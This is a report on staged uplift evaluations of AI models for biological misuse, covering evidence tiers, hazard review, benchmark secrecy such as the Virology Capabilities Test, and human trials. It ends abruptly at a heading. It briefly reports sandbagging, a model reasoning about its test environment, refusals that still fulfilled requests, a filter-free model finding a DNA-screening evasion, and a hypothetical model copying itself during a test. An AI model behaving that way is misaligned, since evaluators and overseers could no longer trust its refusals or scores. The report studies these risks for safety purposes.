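# Staged uplift evaluation of AI systems: realism, hazard review and limited disclosure at each tier of evidence

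## What uplift tests measure and why the tests carry risk

An uplift evaluation measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps people with tasks relevant to misuse, such as work towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers weigh the results when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. The tests range from exam questions that the model answers alone to trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work with a chatbot's help. More realistic tests give better evidence about misuse, but they cost more and can themselves produce dangerous knowledge or cause harm. These costs and risks are the reason for testing in stages, starting with cheap, harmless tests and moving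 towards more realistic ones, with checks in between.

### Uplift, baseline and threat model

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than a comparison group does with a stated baseline, such as the internet without AI or an older AI model. A chatbot that provides a dangerous fact gives little uplift if a search engine returns the same fact in a minute.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose that 10 in 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, 25 in 100 with last year's model and 30 in 100 with a new one. The new model adds 20 successes per hundred people compared with the internet alone and 5 compared with last year's model. Both figures are correct, but a developer who reports only the second assumes that everyone already has access to last year's model.

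Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserves the term for harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. According to the same paper, OpenAI uses the word for changes between model versions, though OpenAI has also used it for human performance in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial that compared people with and without access to GPT-4. The word also implies improvement, but an AI system can mislead its users, so the measured effect may be zero or negative.

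A threat model states who might misuse the system, for what, and with which resources. Without one, evaluators can infer little about danger from a score. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that convenes evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Its *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) requires the evaluator to specify the actor, the setting and the pathway to harm, and then show that the measured capability removes or weakens a bottleneck on that pathway, or makes the harm worse. A model that scores higher on biology questions may make no difference if the actor still lacks materials or hands-on skill.

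The threat model also decides who should take part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse by people with slight technical training. For the biological part, the team recruited people who had completed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. A government could learn little from such a trial about the risk from a disaffected professional.

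NTI distinguishes uplift studies from two other types of evaluation that often appear beside them in developers' documents. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do on specified tasks, and a safeguard evaluation measures whether the controls around the model work. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a safeguard test may still be capable of fulfilling them. None of the three measures biological risk directly, because risk also depends on who tries to cause harm and what other obstacles they face.

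### Why a ratio and a difference can disagree

Evaluators commonly express uplift as a ratio or as a difference. In an invented example, success on one task rises from 1 in 100 people without AI to 2 in 100 with it, and success on a second task rises from 30 in 100 to 60 in 100. The ratio is 2 for both tasks, but the difference is 1 percentage point for the first and 30 for the second. If a thousand people attempted each task with AI, 10 more would succeed at the first than without it, and 300 more at the second. The two measures can also rank tasks in opposite order. A rise from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 has twice the ratio of a rise from 30 in 100 to 60 in 100, but a tenth of the difference.

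Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main metric:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio because it has no units, which should let evaluators compare tasks scored in different ways. This works for success rates but not for many graded scores, because a ratio needs a true zero. On a scale of 1 to 10, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. If the same scale is relabelled 0 to 9, that rise becomes 1 to 3, a tripling, though the work being scored is the same. Vaccaro and colleagues also offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but no task on which more than 20% of people already succeed can reach it. A rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% would therefore not be flagged.

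The ratio has no finite value when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If the true unaided success rate is 1 in 100, a comparison group of 20 people will have no successes about 82% of the time, and one success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite. The safest practice is to report each group's success rate, from which readers can calculate either measure.

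Low success rates, which are typical of difficult, realistic tasks, also make trials large. Under the usual conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 40 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, but about 2,300 in each to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

### A hierarchy of evidence

An evidence tier is a class of evaluation, ranked by how closely its tasks, people and conditions resemble real misuse. This report uses the four tiers in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models for biological risk.

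Theoretical argument is the lowest tier of evidence. It includes reasoning from first principles, interviews with experts, forecasting exercises and the record of past weapons programmes. It persuaded the first funders and researchers to take the subject seriously, but it rarely persuades sceptics. The second tier is evals, which SecureBio defines as any computer-based measure of a model's capability, from a multiple-choice exam to a long task in a simulated research environment. Question tests have known weaknesses. Answers can leak, for example, so evaluators keep some questions private, or "held out", to try to detect memorised or leaked answers. The great advantage of these tests is their low cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs a fraction of that.

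Real-world uplift studies form the third tier. People attempt physical work in a laboratory, and researchers compare those who have AI with those who do not. A trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars, and a newer model may be released two months after it ends. If a trial is poorly designed, with too few participants or too little time to detect an effect, readers may mistake "no effect found" for "no risk". The fourth tier is actual incidents and near-misses. As of early 2026, no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Even an attack might be weak evidence of uplift, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI, and SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already nearly capable.

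Demonstrations have no tier of their own. SecureBio considered placing them between theory and evals, but decided to treat them as a way of presenting evidence from the other tiers. A transcript in which a chatbot gives alarming advice proves that this can happen, and it may impress a minister more than any table of scores. But it has no comparison group, and it does not show how often the advice would be right or whether a novice could use it.

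Written-plan trials are harder to classify. Participants with and without AI write out how they would carry out a task, and experts grade the documents. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2024), published by an association of leading AI developers, classifies studies by method, so it groups these trials with controlled laboratory studies. SecureBio's ranking is based on realism, and a reader commenting on its essay suggested a sub-tier for written-plan trials between evals and laboratory trials. That placement seems right, because a written-plan trial measures people and has a comparison group, which an eval lacks, but its measure of success is a grader's opinion of a document.

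Gupta and colleagues used such a trial to measure two kinds of uplift. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, another only planned without it, and a third had it from the start. Generative uplift, the model's help in making a plan from nothing, was estimated by comparing the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans. Revisionist uplift, the model's help in improving a plan, was estimated by comparing the first group's plans from the two days. This second estimate is weaker because no group revised its plan without the model, so it includes any improvement that another day's work would have brought anyway. Graders sometimes rated the instruction in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains. A model can therefore produce text that looks expert without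 making its users measurably better than people with a search engine.

### Why realism brings danger

The more closely a test resembles real misuse, the more its tasks, its participants' work and its results could help an attacker. A textbook question is no help to an attacker, but marking a realistic task requires a correct answer, and for some tasks that answer is itself dangerous. The participants' best work may also be dangerous, and so may the record of how they got it from the model.

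The vocabulary for these risks comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. The paper distinguishes data hazards, where specific details are dangerous (such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen), from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable reader to cause harm. Attention hazards arise when someone points to an especially potent possibility that was already public. Secrecy does not fully prevent attention hazards, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea learns that the idea is worth having.

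*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) applied this thinking to AI tests. Results can reveal that a new form of attack is feasible. Test questions can serve as training data for someone else's model. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, can yield techniques that work just as well for a criminal.

The conflict also affects the quality of the evidence. SecureBio notes that an eval built closely around a specific threat may have to stay entirely private, which would prevent outside scientists from examining it. Evaluators can partly make up for this by letting trusted auditors repeat the test, but the results most directly relevant to misuse are still the ones the fewest people can check.

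Evaluators often use a stand-in, a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of the dangerous one, but it is hard to know how similar the skills are. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest mapping tasks along several dimensions and accepting a stand-in only if it predicts performance on nearby tasks with an out-of-sample $R^2$ above 0.25. This is a modest threshold, since a stand-in at that level accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in performance. Evaluators also can't check whether results on the harmless tasks predict performance on the dangerous task without carrying out the dangerous task.

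Besides spreading information, tests can cause accidents. Shevlane and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a poorly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers ends with the model doing so. Laboratory trials also carry the usual risks of lab work. Published results can draw attention to a weakness, for instance by naming a model that has extensive knowledge and weak safeguards.

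Uplift tests also carry risk because participants leave knowing more than when they arrived. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI used a different biological agent for each task so that no participant would learn a complete process. It also screened participants, bound them to confidentiality and limited their number, reasoning that every repetition would expose a new group to sensitive material and that other developers would be running their own trials. However, there are statistical reasons to make a trial larger. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) suggest as a rule of thumb that the AI group should be about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1 in 50, the trial needs about 50 people with AI. A trial that accounts for more persistent attackers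 therefore needs more participants, and if the tasks are hazardous, it teaches hazardous skills to more people.

### Ruling a danger out, and ruling it in

Evidence that a dangerous capability is absent (rule-out evidence) is harder to get than evidence that it is present (rule-in evidence). A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the evaluators did not get it to perform as well as it can. NTI accepts low performance as rule-out evidence only if the test was sensitive to the capability and the evaluators had elicited the model adequately. Even small choices matter, since the same model can score differently with its reasoning effort set to "high" than with it set to "max".

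Sources disagree about how much a test can rule out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. SecureBio defends evals partly because they can provide rule-out evidence. The disagreement is limited, though, because SecureBio claims only that a low score from a well-elicited model should raise confidence that the model lacks the capability, and it warns that a determined user may get more from a model than a standard test does.

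Rule-in evidence can also be misleading. Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is. A high score shows that the model has a capability, but showing uplift requires a comparison with people who don't have the model.

The two errors do not cost the same. After a wrong rule-in, a developer restricts a harmless model, users lose something useful for a while, and further testing can put the mistake right. After a wrong rule-out, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and the first correction may be an attack. Suppose the harm from wrongly releasing is $L$, the cost of wrongly restricting is $C$, and the probability that the capability is present is $p$. Restriction is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)C$, that is, when

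$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If wrongly ruling out dangerous uplift does 99 times as much harm as wrongly ruling it in, restricting the system is the better choice once the probability of dangerous uplift passes 1%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and a developer who sets it high enough will never release anything, but wrongly ruling out uplift is clearly the worse error for weapons that could kill on a large scale.

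Ordinary statistical practice guards mainly against false alarms, because it developed to stop scientists from announcing effects that do not exist. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and lighter corrections for testing many outcomes at once. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, which makes a real effect harder to confirm in a trial of the same size. That stricter rule suits scientists claiming a discovery, but Vaccaro and colleagues have the better case for tests meant to give warning. To rule out uplift, they would also require a developer who reports no effect to show statistically that any effect lies within limits fixed beforehand, which a finding of "no significant difference" does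 not establish.

### Review gates, stopping rules and least-disclosing outputs

A review gate is a point at which an evaluation may not proceed or be published until a hazard review has approved it. In a hazard review, people other than those running the test judge whether its conduct or outputs are too dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a gate before data collection, with national AI safety institutes keeping a secure register of planned trials and arranging an independent review of their methods. A gate can also come before publication. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum commits to publishing material there only after domain experts have reviewed it. Hazard review differs from ethics board approval because ethics boards mainly protect participants, and a trial can treat its participants well and still produce a document too dangerous to circulate.

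A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which testing ends or does not move to a more realistic tier. It would be sensible to stop when a cheap test has already given convincing rule-out evidence, or when the existing evidence already justifies the strongest safeguards available, so that a more realistic trial would add danger without changing the decision. Evaluators need to fix the condition beforehand because, once they have results, they can find reasons to continue or stop as they prefer. OpenAI's limit on participant numbers is similar, but it capped exposure without specifying which result should end the testing. Vaccaro and colleagues instead give a trigger for starting a human trial, which applies when scores from cheaper tests predict uplift above a set level.

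A least-disclosing output is the smallest report that still lets its reader make the decision the evaluation was meant to inform. Shevlane and colleagues gave an early example, a possible policy under which a developer would tell its competitors that a model had passed a dangerous-capability threshold but withhold further detail until deployment. How much to disclose depends on both the reader and the finding. An official deciding whether to restrict a model may need only the risk level and some reason to trust that assessment, while an engineer repairing a safeguard needs to know exactly how it failed. Some experts consulted for Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to be able to examine the claim and there is less to withhold.

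### Three scales that look alike

A reporting tier, which is easily confused with an evidence tier, is a class of readers allowed to see a given kind of information from an evaluation. The Forum has three: the public, trusted networks of experts and agencies, and a private circle of those responsible for safeguarding against the risk. Laboratory biosafety levels are a third scale, running from 1 to 4. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, they combine work practices, containment equipment and building design for handling infectious agents. The level depends on a risk assessment of the particular work, so the same organism can require different levels in different experiments. The standard American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and also bases the level on a risk assessment of the work.

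A test's place on one scale does not indicate its place on the other two. A set of written questions about a dangerous virus is an eval, the second evidence tier. Its contents may belong in the most private reporting tier, but it has no biosafety level because nobody handles biological material. A trial in which novices grow a harmless organism at a laboratory bench is one evidence tier higher, but it may need only the lowest biosafety level and can often appear in a public paper.

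## Question tests: the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It is an eval, so it belongs to the second tier of evidence. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, introduced it in 2025. SecureBio's question tests now appear widely in the documents that developers publish with new models. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's account of its own work, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited the tests.

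### Building and scoring the test

Much of the skill in laboratory work lies in finding out why an experiment failed, but many biology exams for AI models ask for facts from textbooks. Each VCT question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with at least a year of graduate research contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

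SecureBio also left out a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. This was SecureBio's own judgement rather than an independent hazard review. The peer reviewers' job was to check that the answers were right.

The questions can be asked in an open-ended or multiple-choice format. In the multiple-response format that SecureBio uses for some of its tests, a model must select all the correct answers, which makes scores look low. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right 24% of the time. Someone guessing at random would do so about 3% of the time.

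For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists portions of the test that matched their self-reported expertise. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. The all-or-nothing format may partly explain the low score. SecureBio's own explanation is that each answer represents a consensus among a few virologists, which individual experts are surprisingly bad at identifying. Models trained on a whole field's writings seem to be better at it. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

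### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored highest in SecureBio's 2025 results, at 43.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. OpenAI's model outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions chosen for their own fields. About three dozen experts took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

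Scores rose further in 2026. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the latter. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview appear in *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of its tests. The highest score in the table comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Model | VCT score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | SecureBio |
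| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI |

These figures don't reliably rank the models, because the organisations may have used different answer formats, tools and settings. SpaceXAI does not state its answer format. SecureBio called GPT-5.6 Sol's result the highest of any model it had tested, but Anthropic reports a higher one for Mythos Preview. SecureBio either had not tested Mythos Preview or had obtained a lower score for it.

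SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, after at least ten runs through the test. A margin this narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the same model answers the same questions again. A fresh set of 322 questions of the same kind could easily move the score by 3 points.

### Keeping the questions secret

SecureBio chose these questions because a web search does not answer them, so besides spoiling the test, a leak could spread advice that is hard to find elsewhere.

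SecureBio's first protection is to restrict access. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic describing VCT as shared across major laboratories through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio licenses its evals to several developers but keeps its newer tests non-public, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers viruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying.

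SecureBio says in its principles for model assessment that it also withholds a separate set of questions from everyone outside the organisation and regularly runs models on them. A model that does much better on the shared questions than on the held-out ones has probably seen the shared ones before. The check works only if the held-out set is large enough. With 50 held-out questions and a score near 50%, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 15 points.

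SecureBio also puts canary strings in its test files. A canary string is a distinctive sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. If it turns up on a public website, the file has leaked, and if a model can reproduce it, the file was probably in the model's training data. The method fails when somebody retypes or paraphrases a question without the string.

When SecureBio runs a test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only summary statistics, so that the developer cannot pick out the questions its model failed and train the model on them. SecureBio's contracts also forbid training on any part of the tests.

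These rules protect VCT less well than they protect the newer tests. A developer that runs VCT itself, as SpaceXAI appears to have done, needs a way to mark the answers and can see which ones its model got wrong. Only the held-out questions would then provide a check that does not depend on the developer's good faith.

### WMDP and the cost of filtering

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, was published in 2024 after hazardous questions were filtered out. Any researcher can therefore run the test, repeat someone else's result or challenge a faulty question, which few people can do with VCT.

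The filtering made WMDP less relevant because it removed the items closest to the misuse the test was meant to warn about, so a high score shows knowledge close to the dangerous kind. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for human experts, but notes that the test focuses on theory and leaves practical usefulness in doubt. Publishing the questions also exposed them to every company that trains on web text.

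VCT has a milder version of the same weakness, since SecureBio excluded its most hazardous material too. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exclusions can misrepresent what a model knows. There may be less public information about laboratory work with a dangerous organism than with a harmless one, but more about the dangerous organism's history as a weapon. A model's skill with the harmless organism may therefore be a poor guide to its skill with the dangerous one.

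Their own benchmark has 1,010 prompts, which can name real agents of concern, and no answer key. Fifteen experts instead graded a model's responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a user would accept them. The team withheld the model's name as a possible information hazard because the model rarely refused. Leaving out the answer key lowers the information hazard of sharing the questions, but the graded responses become sensitive, because a response that experts have marked as accurate and complete is itself an answer key. The design also gives up the cheap automatic marking that makes question tests easy to repeat.

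### How scores can mislead

SecureBio treats scores as lower bounds because elicitation may be weak. Better tools, extra training or more helpful background information can raise them. Refusals also make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Such a model scores below 10% however much it knows if evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, and if they exclude refusals, its score depends on the few questions it answered, which may be easier than the rest.

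The best remedy is to test a version of the model without external filters or learned refusals. SecureBio had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls "railfree". On a task about evading companies' checks on DNA orders, the version meant for launch refused outright, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The method it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, but testing only the launch version would not have shown that the model could find it.

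Leakage raises scores instead. This is fairly harmless when a developer is trying to show that its model is safe, but it matters more when officials use scores to decide which risks deserve attention, or when a company advertises a high score as evidence of scientific ability.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. A model that recognises a test could conceal what it knows, and a developer could suppress its performance on dangerous subjects while its underlying abilities continue to grow. METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced models, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. This weakens any future argument that a low score proves a lack of knowledge, though it is not evidence that the model held back on virology questions, and its high score suggests that it did not hold back much. Held-out questions offer no protection,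 because a model can hide its knowledge equally well on questions it has never seen.

Saturation sets in when scores approach the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish one model from the next. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that the best score on VCT's text-only questions had more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. To compare benchmarks, Justen calculated how far a model had moved from the experts' average towards a perfect score:

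$$\frac{\text{model accuracy} - \text{expert accuracy}}{1 - \text{expert accuracy}}$$

On VCT, this gives 0.28 for o3 and about 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which gives about 0.75 with an expert baseline of 60%, so WMDP is much closer to saturation. VCT can still distinguish between strong models, but they already outscore the human experts used for comparison, and any errors in its answer key put the highest attainable score below 100%.

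The most serious doubt is whether answering VCT questions correctly corresponds to success in a laboratory. In each question, a virologist has already selected and described the relevant details. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and carry out the advice by hand. Novices who took the test with AI scored only 28%, far below the best models working alone, so much of a model's knowledge may never reach its user. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert troubleshooting is needed. This is plausible, but VCT does not test it, and Mueller and Donoughe call the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

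SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record where participants in a laboratory trial failed and check whether benchmark results predict those failures. If a newer model avoided the mistakes on the benchmark, they would have some reason to expect it to help people more in the laboratory. A few expensive trials could then help researchers interpret many cheap tests, but only if the relationship holds from one generation of models to the next.

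### What low and high scores can settle

A model probably needs troubleshooting knowledge to give a novice much help with difficult virology, but that knowledge isn't sufficient. Low scores can therefore be strong evidence against a dangerous capability, but high scores don't settle whether a model has one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice substantial practical help. They expect 95% of models with that ability to score above the expert average, and 10% of models without it. A score below the average then reduces the chance to about 1%. If poor elicitation causes half of the capable models to score below the average, the chance falls only to about 12%.

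Under the original assumptions, a score above the average raises the chance that a model has the practical ability from 20% to 70%. But models have become much better at answering questions, whether or not they have become better at guiding people through experiments. If 90% of models without the practical ability now also score above the average, such a score raises the chance only to 21%, which makes the result almost uninformative even though the questions are as hard as before.

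SecureBio published VCT too late for it to rule out much about the leading models, since the strongest had already outscored the median expert. The test could still be useful for smaller models, or for a model whose developer has removed dangerous biology from the training data. A low score would then suggest that the removal had worked, provided that the evaluators had tried hard to elicit the model's best answers.

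Developers already draw different conclusions from scores above expert level. SpaceXAI judged that Grok 4.6, which scored 67.4%, was below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and would give limited practical help to someone with training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, although Sol, the strongest model in that family, scored only about 54% in SecureBio's test. Both companies also use other evidence, and the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a reader who knew only the VCT scores would have expected the opposite classifications.

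### What an outside reader receives

SecureBio's public report on GPT-5.5 gives much of the information needed to judge whether the test was fair. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions with OpenAI's external biology filters switched off. It ran the later version on four question tests at a very high reasoning setting and published the scores, margins and refusal rates. That version refused none of the VCT questions and outscored every expert who had taken the test. Three experts also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions.

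The questions, the answers and certain details in the quoted conversations are not public. Outsiders can judge whether the conditions were suitable, but they cannot check whether SecureBio marked an answer correctly and have to trust that it did. To earn that trust, SecureBio has adopted rules against accepting funding that depends on its results or letting developers remove unfavourable findings.

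The report also describes a protein-design test on which GPT-5.5 often announced a refusal and then suggested a supposedly safer alternative that met part or all of the original request. On some tasks its accuracy was higher than the share of requests it had agreed to answer, so the refusal rate overstated the protection that refusals provided.

SecureBio concluded from the conversations that the model's refusals probably limited its help to novices, but that the model might still help experienced people plan their work. This is a careful expert opinion, but SecureBio had no comparison group and did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the refusals.

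SecureBio published a shorter summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a link to a full technical report. Comparing headline figures across reports can easily mislead readers. In the summary, for example, the model scored 68% on World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.5 report gave 53.2%. The difference could come from the version tested, the software around the model or the treatment of refusals, and the two public posts do not give enough information to tell which.

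The summary also includes a safeguard evaluation that SecureBio ran after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group. The model answered 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best-performing models refuse over 90%. For an official deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards, that result is more useful than the model's gain of about two points over GPT-5.5 on VCT.

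## Trials on paper and on a computer: OpenAI, Scale AI and Reflection

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows that a model can troubleshoot an experiment, but uplift depends on what people can do with the model's help. The cheapest way to measure uplift is to have people work at a computer, give only some of them the model, and have experts mark what they write. Such a trial needs no laboratory, but it may need a secure room because a participant who does well may have written something dangerous.

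### GPT-4 against the internet

OpenAI's January 2024 trial is now mainly of historical interest because current models are far stronger than GPT-4, but later trials face many of the same trade-offs. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from the idea for a biological threat to its release. The median participant finished in about three hours.

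Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Its graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the answer. The rule suits a process in which one failure stops everything, but it also means a model could help with most of a task and barely raise the score.

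GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, but some of that gain may be extra text rather than extra knowledge, because language models tend to write at length. Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift ratio of 1.15 for this result and 0.94 for a RAND study in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without a language model.

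None of the differences OpenAI measured was statistically significant, partly because the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts give 50 comparisons, so the standard (Bonferroni) correction would lower the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.1%. At the 5% threshold, comparing two groups of 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.1%, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. OpenAI acknowledges that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Its conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" fairly describes the averages, but the study is weak evidence against a larger one.

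Averages are also a poor guide to danger, because a few people who get nearly everything right matter more than many who improve slightly. The researchers therefore counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. More participants reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

Only the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI limited the model to people it had vetted and could watch in person at a secure site, with their phones confiscated. This version also made up for the experts' inexperience with language models, since they did not need to know how to get past refusals. The students used the ordinary GPT-4 and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or a technical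 error, compared with 1% of the experts'.

The experts' larger gain is therefore hard to interpret. They may have been better at using the model's advice, or a model that never refuses may be more useful. Testing both versions with both cohorts would have separated these explanations, but it would also have given students access to an unrestricted model.

Other precautions also weakened the evidence. OpenAI limited sessions to five hours and withheld GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools, although a real attacker would have more time and might have the tools. It also used a different biological agent for each task, so participants never had to make the stages fit together.

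Gryphon's ethics board process covered consent. Since Gryphon also wrote the tasks and graded the answers, it could not serve as an independent hazard reviewer. OpenAI published the scores but withheld the full task list and marking scheme.

### Novices with several models

A trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers, as an attacker could. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic had released it, Claude Opus 4. The comparison group could use the internet but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in Google's search results.

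The trial combined two designs. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through 206 questions from six of the task sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, typically one each, either with or without AI. The often-quoted limit of 13 hours applied only to Long-Form Virology, a single design exercise in six parts. Most questions had a limit of 90 minutes.

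On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. Four of the task sets had scores from experts who had used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the expert average on three. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory work. Novices with AI scored 25.3% on it, and the experts averaged 32.5%.

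The comparison with experts favors the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But extra time cannot fully explain the result, because novices without AI also had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and scored far below the experts' 22.2%.

Long-Form Virology came closer than any other task in the trial to planning a complete hazardous project, but it produced some of the weakest evidence. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, so AI gave no measurable help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper at the start removed much of what the models could have added. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and only about 15 people took part, too few to rule out a benefit from AI.

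### What "4.16 times" means

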